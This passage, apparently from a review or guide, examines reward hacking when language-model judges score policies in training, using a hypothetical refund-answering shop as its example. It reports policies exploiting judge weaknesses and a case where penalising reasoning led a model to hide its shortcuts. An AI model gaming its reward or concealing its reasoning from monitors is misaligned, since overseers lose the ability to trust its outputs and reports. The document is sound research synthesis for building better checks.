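A judge can also apply its instructions correctly and still reward worse answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, using rewards from a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria, or rubric. Three leading models served as an independent panel. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the training judge's newly accepted criteria all three rejected.

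| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but they were of the same kinds. Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points the answer never stated, and mistook a related topic for the right one. Each result comes from a single training run.

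Mahmoud and colleagues also asked the panel to compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to its starting model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

The rubrics' weighting probably explains this. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and only about 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. A keyword list has the same bias in a more extreme form. If the shop gives its judge a checklist of points to mention, the judge will tend to approve the same padded answers that score well on keywords, and the gap will stay small. The shop should instead ask the judge whether the answer is true and whether it resolves the customer's question.

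The same experiments gave a warning sign that needs no second judge. The researchers had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. With the weak judges, this likelihood stopped improving within 100 steps of the point where the panel's ratings peaked, although the training reward was still rising at the end.

### Which weaknesses a policy finds first

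A policy won't find every weakness a judge may have. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants weaknesses to study which ones a policy finds. The policy received an ordinary judge's score, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever its answer had a certain feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. The paper tests four features on two sets of prompts.

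The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to do so sooner if the rewarded feature already occurred in good answers. On the instruction-following prompts, good answers used the favoured words slightly more often than bad ones, and the policy began to exploit them at step 116. Self-praise was less common in good answers, and the policy didn't begin to exploit it until step 478. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the result makes sense because training on the task makes the features of good answers more frequent, so the policy encounters the bonus more often.

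This suggests a particular risk for a keyword reward, because training on it already makes words like "refund" and "receipt" more common. If the judge gives slightly higher scores to replies with those words, both scores would rise together, and we would learn little from the gap between them.

Automatically reading the training log may help in such cases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking* also introduced a language-model agent that searches the recorded prompts, answers and scores for signs of hacking. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect reward checks, the agent flagged all six hacked runs without seeing the judge.

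Lyu and colleagues tried to predict before training which weakness a policy would exploit. For each kind of empty answer, they multiplied how often the starting policy wrote it by how often the judge accepted it, and they called the product exposure. Exposure is easy to calculate, and it uses both rates because training can reinforce an answer only if the policy writes it and the judge rewards it.

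The 36 main runs trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths problems with seven judges. In the 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the weakness exploited first always had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that weakness in only six runs, and the policy's habits alone in two. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% was exploited in only one.

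These results depend on an artificial step, in which the researchers added empty answers to the starting model's earlier training data. They did this because the model almost never wrote such answers (19 of 174,760 responses). Three runs without this addition showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. Few answers passed there, so a false accept had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy problems, consistent with the earlier finding that a false accept gains most in a group with few passes. Blocking a weakness once the policy had begun to exploit it would have delayed exploitation only briefly. In two repeated runs, a rule rejected the pattern that had taken over originally, but another pattern took over only 10 steps later than the first had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

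The shop could make a rough prediction of its own. Suppose 2% of the starting model's answers are bare lists, of which the judge passes 10%, and another 1% are fluent false answers, of which it passes 70%. If the judge read all 256 answers in a batch, about 0.5 lists and 1.8 false answers would get past it per step. The false answers would be the bigger risk, although the policy writes half as many. With sampled audits, the shop would also have to count the unread answers, which keep their full reward. Nobody has tested the prediction in that setting.

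Another approach leaves the judge as it is and changes how the policy learns. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that hacks often occur at sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the answer changes the score a lot. They added a term to training that discourages steep gradients. In an example with a small maths model and a judge that knew the right answers, the true reward collapsed under ordinary training but not with the added term. The method might suit a cross-check, but rare, large penalties also cause abrupt updates, and it isn't clear how they would interact with the added term.

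### What the judge should read

Many policies write out their reasoning before they answer, and showing that reasoning to the judge can be tempting because it could make a false accept obvious. For example, a policy might write, "I don't know the rule on kettles, so I'll just list the usual words."

In October 2026, Google described a case in which such statements were penalised. Its report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* says that in one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts, which made the remaining ones harder to find. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes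 in its reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), which Wong and colleagues cite, also found that penalising signs of hacking in a model's reasoning can fail to stop the hacking and can lead the model to disguise it.

The shop's judge should therefore read only the customer's question, the final answer and the refund policy. The program can save the reasoning for people or a separate monitor to examine, as long as nothing they find there changes the reward for that response. If they find a new kind of hack, the shop can fix the word list or the judge's instructions.

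Hiding the policy's reasoning from the judge reduces the training pressure on that reasoning but may not remove it. Wong and colleagues cite research suggesting that penalties based only on a model's output can also make its reasoning less candid. The same parameters produce the output and the reasoning, so a policy that learns to make a false answer look sound may start to describe the answer that way in its reasoning too.

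## How independent is one language model's check of another?

Even if the judge never sees the policy's reasoning, the two models may have learned the same mistakes from the same training data. A second scorer helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first scorer's.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

If the keyword score and the judge each wrongly accept 10% of bad answers and their errors are independent, as in the agreement gate, 1% of bad answers pass both. If they wrongly accept exactly the same answers, 10% pass both, and the judge catches none of the bad answers that the keyword score accepts.

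For the cases in between, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula

share that both accept = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)),

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. When the error rates are equal, this is the same as the earlier formula for the agreement gate, with ρ in place of c.

The shop needs the judge to catch bad answers with high keyword scores, and the correlation determines how many it catches. The last column of the table gives the penalty that deters such answers, assuming that the shop audits 10% of answers and the judge also flags 5% of useful ones.

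| Correlation of errors | Bad answers both accept | Catch rate on the keyword score's false accepts | Penalty must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 2.35 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% | 3.45 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% | 6.45 |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | no penalty works |

In every row, the judge rejects 90% of bad answers overall. A test on a general collection of bad answers would therefore miss the problem, so the shop should test its judge on answers that the keyword score wrongly rewards.

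A more accurate judge can help as much as a more independent one. If a judge accepts 10% of bad answers and its errors have a correlation of 0.2 with the other scorer's, both scorers accept 2.8% of bad answers. The share is also 2.8% if the judge accepts only 4% of bad answers but the correlation is 0.4.

### Which two scorers share their errors?

The keyword score and the judge fail for different reasons. An answer that only lists the keywords gets a full keyword score, but a language-model judge rarely accepts it. Their errors should therefore be weakly correlated at first, although training can raise the correlation by removing the bad answers that only the keyword score accepts.

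The policy and the judge are both language models, and they may have been trained on much of the same text. Suppose the shop refunds opened kettles only as store credit. Most shops refund the customer's card, so the policy may write that this one does too, and a judge without the shop's rules would probably rate that as plausible. The keyword score wouldn't reveal the error either, because "card" is one of its five words.

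### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one dataset, where 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. In another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

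Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but by only about 2 percentage points on the first dataset and 7 on the second. On the first dataset, this agreement also rose by about 5.5 points for each standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model. A stronger judge from another company makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are more likely to match those of a strong policy.

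These are matches between answers, and judging is a somewhat different task. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested judging directly in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine language models judged free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The researchers then used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure how much each judge's answers agreed with each model's, beyond what accuracy would explain.

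Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, where it was right 51% of the time and the small Qwen model 41%.

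### Self-preference, or questions the judge can't answer

The closest relationship is a model judging its own answers, as in the NVIDIA walkthrough, which uses one model as both policy and judge. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on criteria that a program can verify. On IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 wrongly passed their own failing answers more often than those of unrelated models, though the difference was statistically clear for only two.

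The differences were larger for code, where each criterion was a test that the code had to pass. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. The shop should use a program to check such criteria, because the result won't depend on which model wrote the answer.

Some of a judge's apparent preference for its own answers may not be favouritism. A model's wrong answers tend to come from questions it can't solve, and it may judge any answer to those questions inaccurately. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that the judge had got wrong and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. In 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the apparent self-preference remained after the replacement.

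Problem difficulty could also explain part of the result for GPT-5. A strong model's failing programs come mostly from the hardest problems, where its judgment is worst, while weaker models also fail on easy ones.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the judge gives higher scores to answers in its own style, the shop can use a different model. If the judge lacks information about how the shop refunds opened kettles, the shop can give it the refund policy, because switching to another model that lacks the same information won't help.

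### A relationship through training data

Two models can be related even if different companies built them, because developers often train one model on text that another wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then used the three larger models to judge the copies.

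Judges tended to prefer the copy that had learned from their own text. The researchers express this bias as the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average from the two judges in a pair. The table shows how it depends on the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, for students based on Mistral-7B and the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini:

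| The model that wrote the training data | Bias |
| --- | --- |
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's text | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the judge's family | 2.8% |

The pair of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no bias. The judges could barely recognise their own students' answers, so the bias wasn't deliberate favouritism. Style seems to explain much of it. When another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style, the bias for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

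The shop should therefore find out which models wrote its policy's training data, as well as which company built the policy. A policy trained on GPT-4o's answers is related to a GPT judge, even if another company built it. When the small model learned from the larger model's preferences between pairs of answers, instead of imitating its text, the bias was only 5.2%. Learning from preferences is closer to what happens when a judge supplies part of the reward.

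### Why a fixed bonus differs from an exploitable weakness

A judge that scores models from its own family too highly doesn't necessarily give the policy anything to exploit. Wang and colleagues tested this with policies and learned reward models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. They trained all the reward models on the same preference data, to which each family contributed equally, and matched their accuracy for the main comparisons.

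Before any optimization, reward models scored answers from their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than reward models from other families did. If policies could exploit this family relationship, the unbacked share of the reward gain should have grown faster in same-family training than in cross-family training. At the same distance from the starting model, the difference was 0.002 (95% interval −0.100 to 0.101). There was no sign of a large effect, but a small one is still possible.

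A fixed bonus has little effect on training because advantages are calculated relative to the group average. If a judge adds 0.1 to every answer's score in a group, the average also rises by 0.1, and every advantage stays the same. But if the judge adds 0.1 only to answers with invented details, those answers gain an advantage over the rest, and training makes them more common.

The reward models had such weaknesses, and policies from both families exploited them. When asked about things that don't exist, such as made-up laws and novels, policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details 97% to 100% of the time. The Llama reward model instead gave higher scores to answers that explained how to look something up. Qwen policies trained against it left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, and Llama policies left 98%.

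Training the reward model on more data helped far more than changing the model family. When Wang and colleagues picked the best-scoring of 64 answers, the unbacked share fell from 0.42 with reward models trained on 5,000 preference pairs to 0.17 with those trained on 80,000. Changing the family shifted the share by at most 0.027.

A fixed bonus can still make the shop's check miss a weak answer, because the program compares the gap with a threshold. A weak answer with K = 1.0 and J = 0.45 has a gap of 0.55 and is flagged. If the judge adds 0.1 to every score, the gap falls to 0.45 and the answer is not flagged. Setting the threshold from the starting model's gaps removes this problem, as long as the bonus stays constant.

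The judge's family may still matter. These reward models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters and had all learned from the same preference data, which may have removed some of the differences between families. Large models that judge from a prompt have not had this shared training.

### A judge from another family

The cheapest remedy is to switch to a judge model from another family. Besides the new provider's fees, this takes some work to adapt the prompt and measure the new judge's error rates. It should remove most of the self-preference and some of the preference leakage, but it leaves the mistakes that models from different companies share.

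Gorbett and colleagues tested whether mixing model families helps, using 15 open models from five families. They used probes on the models' internal activations to read whether each model accepted or rejected claims from five datasets. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the shop would learn more by testing particular pairs than by checking whether the models come from different companies.

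Part of that testing doesn't require human labels. The shop could ask each model separately whether opened kettles qualify for a card refund, and whether they qualify only for store credit. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and if both models do so, they share an error. When Gorbett and colleagues applied this method to the models' text answers and adjusted for their tendency to say yes, it exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors. The method misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

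A judge from another model family also gives limited protection against a policy that has learned to evade the first judge, because that evasion carried over to judges not used in training.

### Several judges

Nine judges cost about nine times as much as one, but they provide much less than nine times the information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example by whether one contradicted the other. The majority label from 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

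effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. Five judges would already provide 1.96, and no number of judges with the same correlation could provide more than about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. With independent judges who had the same error rates, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The three most highly correlated pairs of judges all combined models from different companies.

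People disagreed about many of these sentences, which may make the panel look worse than it would on clear questions. But on a set of response comparisons with fixed correct answers, the panel was 92.7% accurate and still worth only 1.99 independent votes.

A panel of judges also can't correct an error that all its members make, because a vote can only return a verdict that at least one member gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of a set of maths problems, more than twice the share that the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and the models were solving them rather than judging answers.

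Panels of judges reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families lowered it on IFEval without reducing accuracy, but didn't remove it.

For the shop, paying for more audits would usually be better than paying for a panel of judges. If three judges decided by majority vote, each with a catch rate of 90% and a false-flag rate of 5%, and their errors were independent, the panel would catch 97.2% of false accepts and wrongly flag 0.7% of good answers. The penalty needed at an audit rate of 10% would fall from 2.35 to 2.07. The same money would pay for one judge at an audit rate of 30%, which lowers the penalty needed to 0.78. A panel is worth considering when the first judge regularly misses one kind of bad answer and the others are known to catch it.

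How the program combines the scores also matters. In the experiment on audit rates, taking the lower score from two reward models of different families gave worse answers than using no remedy.

### A judge that has the answer

Giving the judge the correct answer or a source document, as the shop does with its refund policy, supplies knowledge the judge may lack. The judge can then read that opened kettles qualify only for store credit, whatever it learned about other shops. Each call costs a little more because the prompt is longer, and someone has to write the document and keep it up to date.

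*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compares GPT-4o's verdicts on 235 responses with those of two human raters. GPT-4o, which was given each question with a correct and an incorrect answer, agreed with one rater 90.2% of the time and with the other 86.0%. The two raters agreed with each other 95.7% of the time.

A judge can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts with people's on legal questions that have official answers. The judge accepted only about 3% of the answers that people considered wrong, but rejected 15% of those they considered right, sometimes because an answer was correct but less specific. In the shop's check, rejections of correct answers would be false flags.

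Presentation can mislead even a judge that has the correct answer. The judge in Su's experiment had the correct answer to every question and still accepted many well-formatted responses that lacked it. The judge also can't use the document to settle a question it doesn't cover, and a mistake in the document would affect every audit.

### A periodic human sample

People can find errors that the policy, the judge and the keyword score all share. The shop should include answers with both a high K and a high J in the human sample, because shared errors leave no gap between K and J, so the program never flags them. Reading 100 such answers at two minutes each takes a little over three hours. Even if the readers find no errors, the true error rate among such answers could be about 3%.

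The labels can also correct the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues measured how much more often a judge wrongly sided with a related model than against it. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of labelled examples cut this difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points, while a special prompt and paraphrased answers didn't reduce it.

Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no stronger than the policy it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

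People also disagree with each other. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and reached only moderate agreement (0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Most of their disagreements were about whether a pair was a tie. When two annotators both chose a winner, they usually chose the same one.

Models can agree more closely than people without being more accurate. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam answer that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. Models from three companies gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The examiner who gave it 1 point objected that it left out the decisive section of the law. The models that identified the omission still treated the reasoning as acceptable. This is only one answer, but it shows that one reader may notice something the others miss, so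 the shop shouldn't simply average its readers' scores.

### A check that runs something

A program that checks an action by carrying it out and observing the result can fail, but it doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) compared such a check with a language-model judge on programming tasks. Of 49 tasks from a well-known benchmark, 14 had tests weak enough to accept an incorrect solution.

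Rajan tried to repair 11 tasks by having a language model write new tests. A judge then read each test and decided whether it would catch a known wrong solution. According to the judge alone, this repaired 10 of the 11 tasks.

Rajan then ran the new tests on the benchmark's own correct solutions. A correct solution should pass any sound test, but these solutions failed 65 of 105 tests. One test required a function to convert HTML codes into ordinary characters, though the function was meant to do the reverse. The judge had assessed what the tests would check if they worked, and had missed that many did not work.

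Without the faulty tests, only 3 of the 11 repairs remained. When the program asked for new tests to replace the faulty ones, the number rose to 9. Even that figure depends partly on the judge, because the program ran the tests only on the correct solutions, and the judge decided whether each test would catch the wrong solution.

The model calls for the first repair attempt cost $5.57. Most of the effort in this remedy usually goes into building something to run, and the remedy requires a task whose outcome a program can observe.

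The shop could build a test copy of its returns system. For each audited answer, a program would submit the customer's order, check whether the system grants a card refund or store credit, and compare the result with the answer. This would catch the error about opened kettles even if the policy, the judge and the keyword score all missed it. It would not catch a rude or confusing answer, or a false claim about something the returns system doesn't record. The program must also extract the promised refund type from the answer correctly, and a language model used for this could make some of the same errors as the policy and the judge.
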